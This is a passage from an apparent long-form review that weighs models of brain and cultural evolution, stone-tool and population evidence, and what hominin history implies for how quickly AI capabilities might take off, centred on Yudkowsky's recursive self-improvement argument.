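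These simulations assume a rate of loss and don't explain why accurate copying would evolve. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests that the conditions that favour accurate copying may be stricter than those for social learning in general, which could explain why social learning is common and cumulative culture is rare.

### Brains as stores of knowledge

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, propose that brains evolved to acquire, store and manage useful knowledge, whether animals learn it alone or from others. In their simulation, brains and culture evolve together. A larger brain can hold more knowledge, which helps an animal survive and reproduce, but the burden of a brain rises with the square of its size. On the model's arbitrary scale, an animal with no knowledge has a 25 percent risk of dying before it reproduces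 if its brain size is 50, and is certain to die before it reproduces if its brain size is 100.

The simulation usually begins with 50 groups of ten individuals who learn only by themselves. Over 200,000 generations, brain size can evolve, along with the tendencies to learn from others, to learn from adults other than the parent and to choose knowledgeable teachers. Groups with more knowledge can support more members, who give learners more knowledge to copy. Selection then favours better social learners with larger brains, and their knowledge lets groups grow further.

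Muthukrishna and colleagues count a culture as cumulative if a typical individual would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the group's average level of knowledge alone. Few simulations got that far, and those that did needed four conditions:

- Individuals copied knowledge very accurately.
- Births were not heavily concentrated among the most knowledgeable.
- Individuals learned well enough alone to produce something worth copying, but not so well that copying was pointless.
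- The environment was rich enough for a little knowledge to improve survival a lot.

The fidelity required depended on the starting point. When everyone began as a social learner, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity was above 0.85. But fidelity had to be close to 1 when everyone began as a solitary learner, which Muthukrishna and colleagues consider more realistic. The first social learners have little to learn, which is the same valley Boyd and Richerson found. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they made the start especially hard, because social learners often missed a second chance to learn that solitary learners always had.

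The figure of 0.85 isn't comparable with the thresholds in Enquist and colleagues' model, where fidelity is the chance of acquiring a skill at all. Here it is the average share of a teacher's knowledge that a learner acquires, so at 0.85 a typical learner knows 15 percent less than the teacher. Knowledge can still grow if a few learners happen to surpass their teachers and the next generation chooses to learn from them.

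In this model, extra intelligence is useful long before culture takes off, because larger brains can help solitary learners. The later runaway growth depends on what those learners have discovered. The threshold is therefore the weaker kind, with moderate returns at low levels of ability and much larger returns later.

In simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 among species that relied mainly on social learning and 0.42 among the rest. For comparison, they quote 0.48 to 0.61 for real primates. The match is loose, and the real correlation changes with the data and the measure of brain size. The simulated correlation also depends on the parameter values the researchers chose.

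In the simulations, brains shrank when social learners replaced solitary ones, because copying let them acquire knowledge without the brainpower needed to discover it. Brains grew again only later. This leads to a more specific prediction for the fossil record, that brain size should fall before it rises. Gingerich's series of skulls shows no obvious fall before hominin brains began to grow, but such a sparse record could miss a short decline, or the change to social learning could have come earlier.

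Another simulation suggests that the conditions might be less narrow. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, also found that brains and culture could drive each other's growth. This was more likely when some of the behaviours animals copied helped the individual and others helped the group, a mixture that made runaway growth possible under varying levels of migration and competition between groups. It still required a species that could occasionally invent useful behaviours that took considerable brainpower to learn.

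### Competition for mates

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) models the arms race between social rivals that Humphrey described. Males in small populations invent strategies for winning contests over mates, and other males can learn them. One set of genes controls how easily a male learns, and another controls how many strategies his brain can hold. Both traits reduce survival. A male's chance of winning a contest depends on how much better his strategies are than his rival's.

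The simulated populations went through three phases. For thousands of generations they barely changed, because neither the ability to learn nor the capacity for strategies benefits a male without the other. Each trait is harmful on its own, so this is another fitness valley. Eventually, random mutation and drift produced both traits together, and learning and capacity rose rapidly. The growth ended when the reduced survival of large-brained males balanced their mating success, or when capacity reached the model's maximum.

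With parameter values that Gavrilets and Vose consider realistic, the wait lasted 5,000 to 25,000 generations. It was shorter in larger populations and when more genes affected each trait, since both supply more new variation. So a long wait followed by a sudden rise doesn't require a sudden change in the environment.

The wait is also a problem if the model is meant to explain why humans are unique. At 25 years per generation, it lasts only about 125,000 to 625,000 years, and many primates have competed for mates for far longer. Gavrilets and Vose say they aren't trying to explain why the explosion happened only in the human lineage. Their model also starts with animals that learn nothing from one another, unlike any living ape.

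The speed of the explosion in the model fits the fossil record poorly. Substantial abilities evolved within 5,000 to 10,000 generations of the explosion's start, or 125,000 to 250,000 years. Hominin skulls show that brains grew over about two million years, perhaps with a long pause, rather than over the couple of hundred thousand years that Gavrilets and Vose described.

Gavrilets and Vose's model also conflicts with Muthukrishna and colleagues' model on the effect of unequal reproduction. In Gavrilets and Vose's simulations, giving the most successful males more mates shortened the wait and led to larger brains. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulations, strong inequality usually prevented cumulative culture. One likely reason is that larger-brained animals in the latter model also learn better alone, so intense competition can favour solitary learning. In Gavrilets and Vose's model,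 males invent strategies at the same low rate whatever their brains are like, so a larger brain helps only those who copy. Evidence on how unequal reproduction was among early hominins would therefore favour one model over the other.

### Ecological challenges and the growth of the brain

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models how an individual divides energy between brain, body and reproduction when it faces different kinds of challenge. According to Muthukrishna and colleagues, the model produced human-sized brains when 60 percent of the challenges were ecological, 30 percent involved cooperation and 10 percent were competition between groups. Competition between individuals contributed little.

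This result counts against the arms race that Gavrilets and Vose describe. But the percentages are the mixture that makes the model produce humans, not a measurement of how early hominins spent their time. A model with different assumptions about how skill turns into energy could require a different mixture.

González-Forero later revised the explanation in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), using the model mentioned earlier, in which brains evolved to be larger as a side effect of selection for fertility. In that model, the genes that enlarge brains also increase the number of ovarian follicles (the structures in which eggs mature) that are close to ovulation late in development, and selection favours having more of these follicles.

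Biologists describe this kind of correlated growth by extending the breeder's equation to two traits. In simplified form:

change in brain size = *G*<sub>BB</sub> × *s*<sub>B</sub> + *G*<sub>BF</sub> × *s*<sub>F</sub>

Here *s*<sub>B</sub> and *s*<sub>F</sub> are the strengths of direct selection on brain size and on follicles. *G*<sub>BB</sub> is the genetic variation in brain size, and *G*<sub>BF</sub> measures how much the same genes affect both traits. If *s*<sub>B</sub> is zero, brain size still increases as long as selection favours follicles and *G*<sub>BF</sub> is positive.

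Ecology and culture still matter in the 2024 model because the genetic link between brains and follicles arises during development only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and, apparently, cumulative culture. If this is right, the rapid increase in brain size in the fossil record needn't mean that the fitness return to intelligence had risen. The explanation would be weakened if living people lacked the genetic link, or if there were good evidence that selection had favoured larger brains directly.

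González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose choosing between hypotheses by turning each into a model that predicts how brain and body size change over evolution and as an individual grows up. Researchers would then keep the models that best explain the data. The simulations of culture and mating competition can't yet be tested this way, because their brain measures use arbitrary scales.

### Where the thresholds come from

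The models disagree about what changes sharply, and some of their thresholds come from numbers that the researchers chose.

| Process | What changes sharply | What sets the result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation where few have skills | The payoff, which is negative when imitators are rare and positive when they are common | Cost of imitation, difficulty of the skill, number of animals to watch |
| Copying along a single chain | Nothing; the skill's expected life rises steeply but smoothly | Fidelity |
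| Copying from several individuals | Whether a skill can survive, at *np* = 1 | Fidelity, social contact, chance of reinvention |
| Accumulation of traits | Whether traits build up | Chosen rates of gain and loss |
| Brains as stores of knowledge | Whether culture becomes cumulative | Chosen fidelity, reproductive inequality and environment; starting population |
| Competition for mates | The payoff, which is positive only when two harmful traits occur together | Supply of mutations, population size, number of mates for winners |
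| Ecological challenge and development | No threshold in payoff is needed | Mixture of challenges, genetic link between brain and follicles |

The threshold at *np* = 1 is for the survival of a skill. It creates a threshold in the returns to intelligence only if animals need that skill to benefit from being more intelligent. An animal that uses its brain mainly to find food by itself could benefit steadily from greater intelligence whether *np* is above or below 1.

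When these models produce a threshold, it depends on how well animals copy, how many others they can learn from, or whether two traits happen to evolve together. None of the models contains a fixed level of general intelligence at which returns suddenly rise, so two species with equal general intelligence could be on opposite sides of a threshold.

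## Tools, numbers and range of early humans

Hominin brains grew over some two million years. Tools, hearths and butchered bones show some of what hominins did with their larger brains, which skulls can't show. The genomes of living people give a rough estimate of how many ancestors they had. If larger brains steadily improved what hominins could do, their tools should have improved over the same period.

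### Counting the steps in a stone tool

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) scored toolmaking techniques from that time onwards by counting the steps in each, which they call procedural units. Knocking sharp flakes off a cobble takes far fewer steps than techniques such as the Levallois method, in which the toolmaker first shapes the stone so that the next blow releases a flake of a planned form.

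Paige and Perreault also needed to know how complex a tool can be without cumulative culture. They based their estimate on the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, on experiments with people who had never made stone tools, and on stones flaked at random. A sequence much longer than these baselines probably took generations of improvement. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges for three periods:

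| Years ago | Procedural units | Compared with the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3–1.8 million | 1–6 | Within them |
| 1.8 million–600,000 | 4–7 | Overlapping or slightly above |
| After 600,000 | 5–18 | Far above, for the most complex tools |

For more than a million years, *Homo erectus* and its relatives had brains about twice the size of an ape's, yet the longest toolmaking sequence grew by only one step. It then grew by eleven steps in about half that time. This looks like a threshold, and it fits models in which knowledge accumulates only once individuals copy well enough from enough others. In Gingerich's series, brains also began growing again around 700,000 years ago, after a long pause. Larger brains may have made better copying possible, or richer culture may have made larger brains more useful.

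The loss of older sites could exaggerate the jump. Suppose hominins always left the same number of sites, and half of the surviving sites disappear every 200,000 years. Archaeologists would find only 1/8 as many sites from 600,000 years ago as from today, and 1/512 as many from 1.8 million years ago. A larger sample is more likely to include rare, elaborate techniques, so the top of the range would rise even if toolmaking never changed. But a larger sample should also include more of the simplest techniques, yet the bottom of the range rose from one step to four and then five. The change in toolmaking is therefore probably real, although the size of the jump is less certain.

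The date when hominins began to rely on cumulative culture is also uncertain. Paige and Perreault say they did so by at least 600,000 years ago, so they may have started earlier. Key (2026) notes in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* that toolmakers in southern Africa were already preparing stones to produce large, standardised flakes about 900,000 years ago.

### Copying and reinvention

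A tool that one person could invent alone is poor evidence of cumulative culture. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues that individuals could have invented the first methods of flaking stone without learning them from others. The Oldowan, the simple flake technology that began about 2.9 million years ago, seems to have lasted without interruption. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated African sites long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make stone tools. Either unbroken teaching or frequent reinvention would produce such a record.

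Chimpanzees do less well at making stone tools without a teacher. Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and Archer (2021), in *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, suggest that the skill may have evolved after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Chimpanzees' hands may be part of the reason. Key notes that they have short thumbs and lack the separate muscle that lets people press hard with the thumb tip.

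Proffitt (2018) reports that wild chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire have cracked nuts with stones for more than 4,000 years. At 25 years per generation, that is at least 160 generations. This is good evidence that the tradition is durable, but not that chimpanzees have improved it.

Nut-cracking can also look simple or complex depending on how researchers divide it. A study reported by the University of Oxford counted each time a chimpanzee grasped a nut, passed it between its hands or placed it on the anvil, and recorded about 8,260 actions for just over 300 nuts, or roughly 27 per nut. Procedural units are much coarser, and the baselines that include chimpanzee tools reach only about six of them. *Cognition from capuchin rock pounding to Lomekwian flake production* compares mental demands instead, and places nut-cracking fairly close to the simplest flaking at Lomekwi 3 but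 well below the site's bipolar technique, in which the toolmaker rests the stone on an anvil and strikes it from above.

Whether chimpanzees have cumulative culture depends partly on the definition. If the definition only requires one individual to build on another's improvement, small steps might count. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) require that no individual could have invented the result alone, and they say that animal cultures don't readily meet this stricter test.

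### Food, fire and hunting

The number of steps needed to make a tool measures what toolmakers knew, but a tool made in few steps can still be very useful. Cut marks on bones show that Oldowan toolmakers butchered animals with their flakes. Key describes experiments in which slicing or pounding food before eating it greatly reduced the work of chewing. Teeth became smaller from *Australopithecus* to *Homo*, and guts had shrunk by 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago. If tools made these changes possible, then more than a million years before complex tools appeared, a technology of six steps or fewer was already helping hominins survive.

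New behaviours also appeared more gradually than the step counts suggest. In Key's account, hominins regularly made bone tools by 1.5 million years ago and barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago. They may have used fire between 1.5 and 1.0 million years ago and certainly did by 780,000 years ago. Wooden spears, digging sticks and structures date from at least 400,000 years ago. Key thinks spears may be much older, because wood rarely survives and the shoulder of *Homo erectus* was already suited to throwing.

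Hunting is harder to date than toolmaking, because a cut-marked bone may come from an animal that a lion killed. The bones show that, over time, hominins reached more medium-sized and large carcasses before other animals had stripped them. Researchers still dispute whether meat became a larger part of the diet overall. Arizona State University reports consistent evidence of controlled fire and hearths in the Middle Pleistocene (about 774,000 to 129,000 years ago), along with stone blades fixed to handles.

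### A late revolution or a slow build-up

A much later threshold would have to fall within the history of our own species. According to the "human revolution" model, modern behaviour appeared suddenly across Africa, Europe and Asia 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Its supporters attributed this to an advance in cognition, perhaps from a reorganised brain and the origin of language. If this is right, a small change in how brains worked had very large effects, since brains were already as large as today's.

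McBrearty and Brooks (2000) rejected this model in *The revolution that wasn't*. They argued that the components of modern behaviour built up gradually in Africa, with the first signs appearing in Middle Stone Age technology 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. On this view, Europe's record seems abrupt because people arrived there with skills that had developed elsewhere.

The two sides disagree about how much evidence an early date requires. A defender of the late date, quoted in a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, accepts early art only if archaeologists find many clearly patterned objects in deep, sealed layers. This standard guards against mistaking a few accidental scratches for art, but it also favours recent periods, from which more objects survive.

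Colagè and d'Errico took 103 cultural traits from the past 3.3 million years and judged what kind of teaching each would need to pass from one generation to the next. They infer that hominins could explain things to one another openly, perhaps with gestures and speech, by 600,000 years ago, and that the crucial period for modern language was between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Although these dates depend on modern archaeologists' judgements of how hard ancient skills were to learn, as Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge, they don't point to one late leap.

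Symbolic objects rapidly become more common in the archaeological record after about 45,000 years ago. Colagè and d'Errico cite a test by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who concluded that this rise is too large to be an effect of preservation. They also cite Stibbard-Hawkes, who found that present-day African foragers may leave few lasting traces of symbolic behaviour because they move often and use materials that decay. People can therefore have fully modern minds long before they leave many symbolic objects for archaeologists to find.

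On the podcast Many Minds, Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will discussed their update of McBrearty and Brooks's work. They said people have probably had the same complex abilities for the last few hundred thousand years but expressed them only in some places and periods, partly because populations grew and shrank. This explains the early, scattered finds better than a single late mutation does. The burst after 45,000 years ago could therefore reflect larger or better-connected populations, without any gain in individual intelligence.

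### How many ancestors

Geneticists estimate ancient numbers from the differences between living people's genomes. They measure effective population size, the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population that would have the same genetic diversity. In such a population of constant size *N*, two copies of a gene descend from a single ancestral copy that existed, on average, this long ago:

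2*N* generations

With 20-year generations, that is 400,000 years for a population of 10,000 and 4 million years for one of 100,000. Very old differences between gene copies therefore suggest a large ancestral population.

*Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* applied this reasoning to samples of 60 copies of each gene. If the effective size had always been 10,000, only 2 percent of genes should have a common ancestor more than 2 million years old. If it had always been 100,000, nearly all should. The actual figure was 19 percent, which fits a fall from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago. The model assumes a single sudden fall, so a more gradual decline could also fit.

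Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*, proposed a far more drastic fall. They inferred from the genomes of 3,154 living people that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. If they are right, a large-brained hominin remained close to extinction for 117,000 years.

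In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya is likely a statistical artifact*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) challenge this result because the signal appeared in African populations but not in others. The two groups separated less than 100,000 years ago, so a much older bottleneck should have affected the ancestors of both.

Deng and colleagues then tested Hu's method, which counts how many genetic variants occur once in the sample, how many occur twice, and so on. Very different population histories can produce nearly the same counts, so the team simulated genomes from a history with only a mild decline, designed to match the counts expected from the severe bottleneck. Two other methods roughly recovered the mild decline, but Hu's method gave a severe bottleneck instead. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, also found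 that a model without the bottleneck fits the real data better.

Archaeology gives the bottleneck little support. Ashton and Stringer (2023), in *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, note that fossils and sites from this period are scarce. In comments quoted by Popular Archaeology, they add that humans were probably widespread at the time. If so, whatever caused any bottleneck had limited or brief effects on other human populations. The severe bottleneck is therefore doubtful, although a milder decline remains possible.

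Even without a bottleneck, an effective size of around 10,000 is small. Living people are less genetically diverse than chimpanzees or orangutans, which suggests that our ancestors were no more numerous than other apes for much of the last million years. But effective size is usually well below the true number of individuals. It also leaves out populations with no living descendants, so *Homo erectus* could have been common in Asia without affecting these estimates.

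### Range and extinction

Hominins spread long before they became numerous. *Homo erectus* had reached Eurasia by about 1.8 million years ago and later lived as far away as Java. No other great ape lives on more than one continent today. This expansion came before most of the growth in hominin brains and more than a million years before complex stone tools, so it is good evidence that a species could do well with an intermediate level of ability. *Homo erectus* also had legs and feet much like ours, suited to travelling long distances, so its brain doesn't fully explain its spread.

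The expansion also had setbacks. *Discontinuity of Human Presence at Atapuerca during the Early Middle Pleistocene* describes a striking shortage of European sites after about 800,000 years ago. Europe may have been almost empty, or small groups may have survived in a few refuges. Poor preservation is a less convincing explanation, since stone tools last very well and are plentiful from the preceding period.

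Every hominin species except ours died out. Key counts up to 15 species that overlapped in time with Oldowan tools. Larger brains didn't reliably protect them, since the large-brained Neanderthals also disappeared about 40,000 years ago. But extinction doesn't mean that a species' intelligence was useless. *Homo erectus* lasted for about 1.7 million years, more than five times as long as *Homo sapiens* has so far.

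### The weight of humanity

Humans are now dominant among large animals. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the carbon in the bodies of all living things. Humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes, livestock 0.1 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion, so humans together weigh nearly nine times as much as all wild mammals. Newer figures in Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) put the ratio above seven, with humans making up 36 percent of mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent.

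The figures for wild mammals are the least certain. In *Reply to Santini et al.*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) defend their estimate against a method that gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, a total they consider far too high. Even that total would be only about a seventh of the 398 million tonnes that humans weigh. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* questions estimates of how many large mammals lived before humans spread. If there were more than estimated, total mammal biomass has grown less than Bar-On and colleagues calculated, but the same mammals would still dominate today.

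This dominance is very recent. According to *Circling the drain*, about 4 million people were alive 11,000 years ago, around the start of farming. At an average of 50 kilograms each, they weighed 200,000 tonnes, or about 0.2 percent of the 90 million tonnes that Our World in Data gives for land mammals at roughly that time. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* supplies the two later population figures, from which the growth rates follow:

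| Date | People | Growth since previous date | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 years ago | 4 million | – | – |
| 1700 | 600 million | 150-fold | About 1,500 years |
| 2023 | 8 billion | 13-fold | About 90 years |

About two-thirds of the doublings in human population since the start of farming happened before 1700, but more than 90 percent of the increase in the number of people came later. Farming had already transformed the balance between species by the time industry spread. In 1850, humans and livestock weighed about 200 million tonnes, compared with 50 million for wild land mammals. Total mammal biomass has since quadrupled, with the help of fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and more productive crops.

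Foragers had large effects on other species despite their small numbers. Our World in Data notes that fewer than 5 million people were probably alive when humans helped drive many of the largest mammals to extinction. Human biomass alone would not reflect this impact. Biomass is also a strange measure of the rewards of intelligence, because cattle slightly outweigh people, and Bar-On and colleagues find that a single species of Antarctic krill weighs nearly as much as humanity.

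### Individual gains and the success of a species

Brain growth and population growth measure different returns to intelligence. Selection favours a larger brain if individuals who have one leave more descendants than their neighbours, even if the species gains nothing. Suppose the food in a region supports 10,000 hominins, and an inherited improvement in memory helps its carriers find food before others do, so they raise 1 percent more young. In a simple model, the improvement spreads from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 920 generations, or 23,000 years. Nearly everyone then has a better memory, but the region still supports 10,000 hominins because the amount of food hasn't changed.

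A new ability increases a population only if it increases the food supply, opens new territory or lowers deaths that had been limiting the population. So the early human population could have stayed small throughout two million years of brain growth. That growth is evidence that individuals benefited from larger brains well before the species became dominant, unless brains grew as a side effect of selection for something else, as in González-Forero's model.

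We can't infer the value of a further gain in intelligence from the late rise in human numbers. The population grew 2,000-fold in 11,000 years while brains stayed about the same size or shrank. Over that time, each generation inherited a larger stock of knowledge, crops, animals and machines. A certain level of intelligence may have been necessary to begin this process, and *Homo erectus* might never have farmed however long it survived. But people had probably reached that level tens of thousands of years before farming began, so we can't locate such a threshold from the timing of the rise.

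The archaeological record also makes the early benefits look smaller than they were. A hominin who remembered where to find water in a drought might have saved a whole family and left no trace, whereas fields, cities and factories leave obvious remains.

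## Arguments from the record to the speed of AI takeoff

Humans came to dominate other animals long after most of their brain growth. Some writers expect AI to become powerful as abruptly as humans did, while others think the human rise had causes that AI development doesn't share.

Yudkowsky gives the most detailed case for an abrupt rise. He asks whether an AI that improves itself would gain enough ability from each improvement to find the next one. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In the first pile, built in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

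Yudkowsky looks to hominin evolution for evidence on whether returns fall as intelligence rises. His argument has five steps:

1. If extra thinking had brought hominins little benefit, better-organised brains would have shrunk, because they could do the same work with less tissue. Hominin brains grew instead.
2. If each gain in intelligence had needed far more selection than the last, later gains should have taken much longer. The growth curve looks straight or somewhat steeper towards the present.
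3. If returns had fallen, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have nearly caught up. None has.
4. Some of the human advantage may come from crossing a threshold in communication, which can happen only once. But other thresholds probably lie ahead.
5. An AI that can add hardware and rewrite its own algorithms should therefore gain a great deal by doing so.

Apart from the point about communication, this argument supports steady or rising returns, not thresholded ones. The takeoff would be abrupt because an AI might be able to redesign itself, whereas cleverer hominins could not redesign their own brains. Evidence that the benefits of intelligence grew gradually in animals therefore doesn't rule out a fast takeoff.

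### What the growth of brains rules out

The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets it do the same work with 19 percent. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should save the energy by shrinking the brain. If more thinking is valuable, each gram of brain now brings more benefit for the energy it uses, and the brain should grow. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource. For example, people may spend more on lighting after it becomes cheaper, because they use so much more of it.

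Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the benefit of ability levels off. Suppose selection settles on the brain size that maximizes the fitness gained from ability minus the fitness lost to brain tissue. The table shows what happens if each gram of brain comes to provide twice as much ability *A* while reducing fitness by the same amount as before.

| Benefit is proportional to | Brain size | Ability |
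|---|---|---|
| √*A* | Doubles | Rises fourfold |
| log *A* | Stays the same | Doubles |
| −1/*A* | Falls by 29 percent | Rises by 41 percent |

Returns diminish in all three cases, but the brain shrinks only in the last. Brain growth is therefore evidence against sharply diminishing returns, but it is compatible with returns that diminish more gently. Yudkowsky uses it only to argue against sharply diminishing returns.

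Even this assumes that the effort needed to feed a given amount of brain tissue stayed the same. In the second case, halving that effort would double the brain's size without any change in its organisation. Hominins may well have obtained energy more easily, since they had stone tools to cut and pound food and later had fire. Larger bodies also account for roughly a third of the threefold increase in hominin brain size on a logarithmic scale (a factor of 1.5 for body size and 2.1 for the rest). If González-Forero is right that brains grew as a side effect of selection for fertility, their growth is not evidence about the returns to thinking.

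Yudkowsky also thinks that better algorithms mattered more than bigger brains. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, he would expect humans to have evolved much sooner. The fossils show that brains grew far more slowly on average than selection could have made them grow. But a shortage of energy could have slowed growth just as easily as a shortage of good algorithms.

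SAPIENS reports Herculano-Houzel's view that a small change in brain organisation more than 60 million years ago, soon after primates separated from their rodent-like relatives, made human brains possible. This would fit Yudkowsky's idea that better organisation makes additional brain tissue more valuable, but the full benefit would have taken tens of millions of years to appear.

He also rejects models in which equal gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware, because going from *Australopithecus* to humans did not take a hundredfold larger brain. But the brain grew threefold, which is less than two doublings. If each doubling brought one equal gain, hominins would have made fewer than two such gains, and nothing in the fossils contradicts that. To reject the model, we would need to know that the difference in ability amounts to many equal gains, and we have no unit for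 measuring ability.

Yudkowsky accepts that returns may have levelled off in very recent human evolution. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people, and human heads don't seem to be quite as large as childbirth allows. If brains did shrink after the Ice Age, his reasoning would suggest that further thinking had become less valuable to individuals, or that extra brain tissue had become less useful for thinking.

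### A steeper curve and stronger selection

Yudkowsky argues that progress didn't slow down by comparing the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, about 3.2 million years, with the 1.8 million years from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. He admits that these names only mark points in the fossil record, and that the second interval could have brought much less improvement. He relies more on the graph of brain size and on signs of language, tools and fire, which he thinks look roughly linear or a little steeper than linear.

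The fossils are better evidence that brains grew than they are for any particular growth curve. Gingerich found two long pauses in growth, while Miller and colleagues found acceleration in averages for about ten species. Toolmaking got only slightly more complex for more than a million years and then advanced quickly. None of these patterns looks like a steady slowdown. But brain growth could have accelerated despite diminishing returns if larger brains became easier to fuel, so the growth curve doesn't show how much each addition to intelligence was worth.

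Selection on intelligence may also have grown stronger. Yudkowsky notes that competition between humans is much more likely to depend on intelligence than competition between scorpions is. If so, later hominins may have improved faster even though each unit of selection achieved no more than before. He thinks this could easily explain the apparent acceleration.

He doesn't think it leaves much room for falling returns, because a mutation with a very small benefit is unlikely to spread. If a mutation raises fitness by a fraction *s* in a population of *N*, its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2*s*, and the expected time in generations is:

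2 ln(*N*) / *s*

A mutation with a 3 percent fitness advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, and takes about 875 generations to do so. Mutations with smaller advantages are less likely to spread and take longer, so Yudkowsky argues that the benefit of each mutation can't have fallen very far while intelligence was still evolving.

This limit is quite loose. With an advantage of 0.03 percent and a population of 10,000, the formula gives about 61,000 generations, or 1.5 million years at 25 years per generation. This fits within the period of hominin brain growth, and many such mutations could spread at once. The benefit of a typical mutation could therefore have fallen a hundredfold without stopping evolution, though progress would have slowed unless there were many more useful mutations.

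Sexual selection is a larger problem. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny advantage in intelligence can bring a large advantage in reproduction. Yudkowsky concedes that an AI working out how proteins fold would get no such extra reward for being slightly better than a rival. He therefore lowers his estimate of the returns to intelligence to the extent that sexual selection drove its evolution.

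The concession should extend beyond mates to social rivals. In an arms race between rivals, fitness returns can also stay high while each addition to intelligence helps less and less with problems outside the group. If Humphrey's account of primate intelligence is right, this could explain much of hominin brain growth.

### The missing rivals

Yudkowsky compares intelligence with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over by having far better poison than its competitors. If returns to selection for intelligence fell sharply, he would expect many species to be near the top in intelligence too. For example, chimpanzees should have begun using simple language during the long time hominins took to develop complex grammar.

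*Homo sapiens* had rivals until recently, though. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and several other hominins lived at the same time as early *Homo sapiens*. All of them died out, so the survival of a single species is weak evidence about how the competitors compared. Mills and colleagues suggest that the first species to dominate may also have kept others from following.

Diminishing returns also would not necessarily make other species catch up. Crows, dolphins and forest apes face different trade-offs and constraints, so they could all have diminishing returns and still stop at different levels of intelligence.

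### One-time gains from communication

Human scientists can draw on the work of millions of other people, including the long dead, in a way that chimpanzees can't. Yudkowsky recognises that this makes comparing the two species misleading. The more of our success we credit to communication and large populations, the less we can credit to better individual brains. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, a machine can't get the same gain by crossing it again.

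He replies that humans may be barely over the threshold. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and share whole skills. But he acknowledges that the first small amount of sharing might matter most. Suppose 100 million people each do one lifetime of thinking, and a civilisation's achievements depend on the largest pool of thought that anyone can use. With no sharing, that pool is one lifetime. If people can share 1 percent of their thinking, it is about a million lifetimes. Raising the share to 99 percent multiplies the pool by only another 99.

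The invention of printing is evidence against such a sharp drop in returns, because it seems to have led to larger gains than speech or writing had. Better copying can also continue to help once a skill can survive, because the skill then lasts longer. The biological evidence strongly supports the view that communication is part of the human advantage. Small children did no better than chimpanzees on physical problems but were much better at learning from others, and the human population later soared without any increase in brain size.

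Another possible one-time gain is generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no mind can be more general than a human one. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the point about communication. With unlimited time and paper, a person who can't understand linear algebra could carry out by hand every step of a program that simulates a great mathematician and still not understand linear algebra.

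Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, questions the analogy between chimpanzees and humans. He quotes Ramez Naam, who argues that future technologies won't be beyond human understanding because they will still obey the laws of physics and people can describe them with the tools of economics, game theory and information theory. Yudkowsky agrees that people can grasp every future technology they can now imagine, but doesn't think this is strong evidence that greater powers of abstraction would be useless. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* leaves open whether another such divide exists above humans. The animal record can't settle this because it contains no species more intelligent than humans.

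### From natural selection to engineering

Even a correct account of hominin evolution would predict AI progress only if engineers faced similar difficulties. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should generally find improvements easier, because foresight should let them overcome many obstacles that stop natural selection, and the reverse should rarely happen. For example, natural selection has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are useless, but an engineer can plan the whole wheel in advance.

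Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI with the intelligence of *Homo erectus* and then needed another 90 to reach the human level. He reasons from natural selection, which took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to reach us. He also sees a gap in this reasoning, because engineers could find the early steps vastly easier than natural selection did and the last steps only slightly easier. Their progress would then be faster at every stage but could still slow down near the human level.

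### What selection favoured

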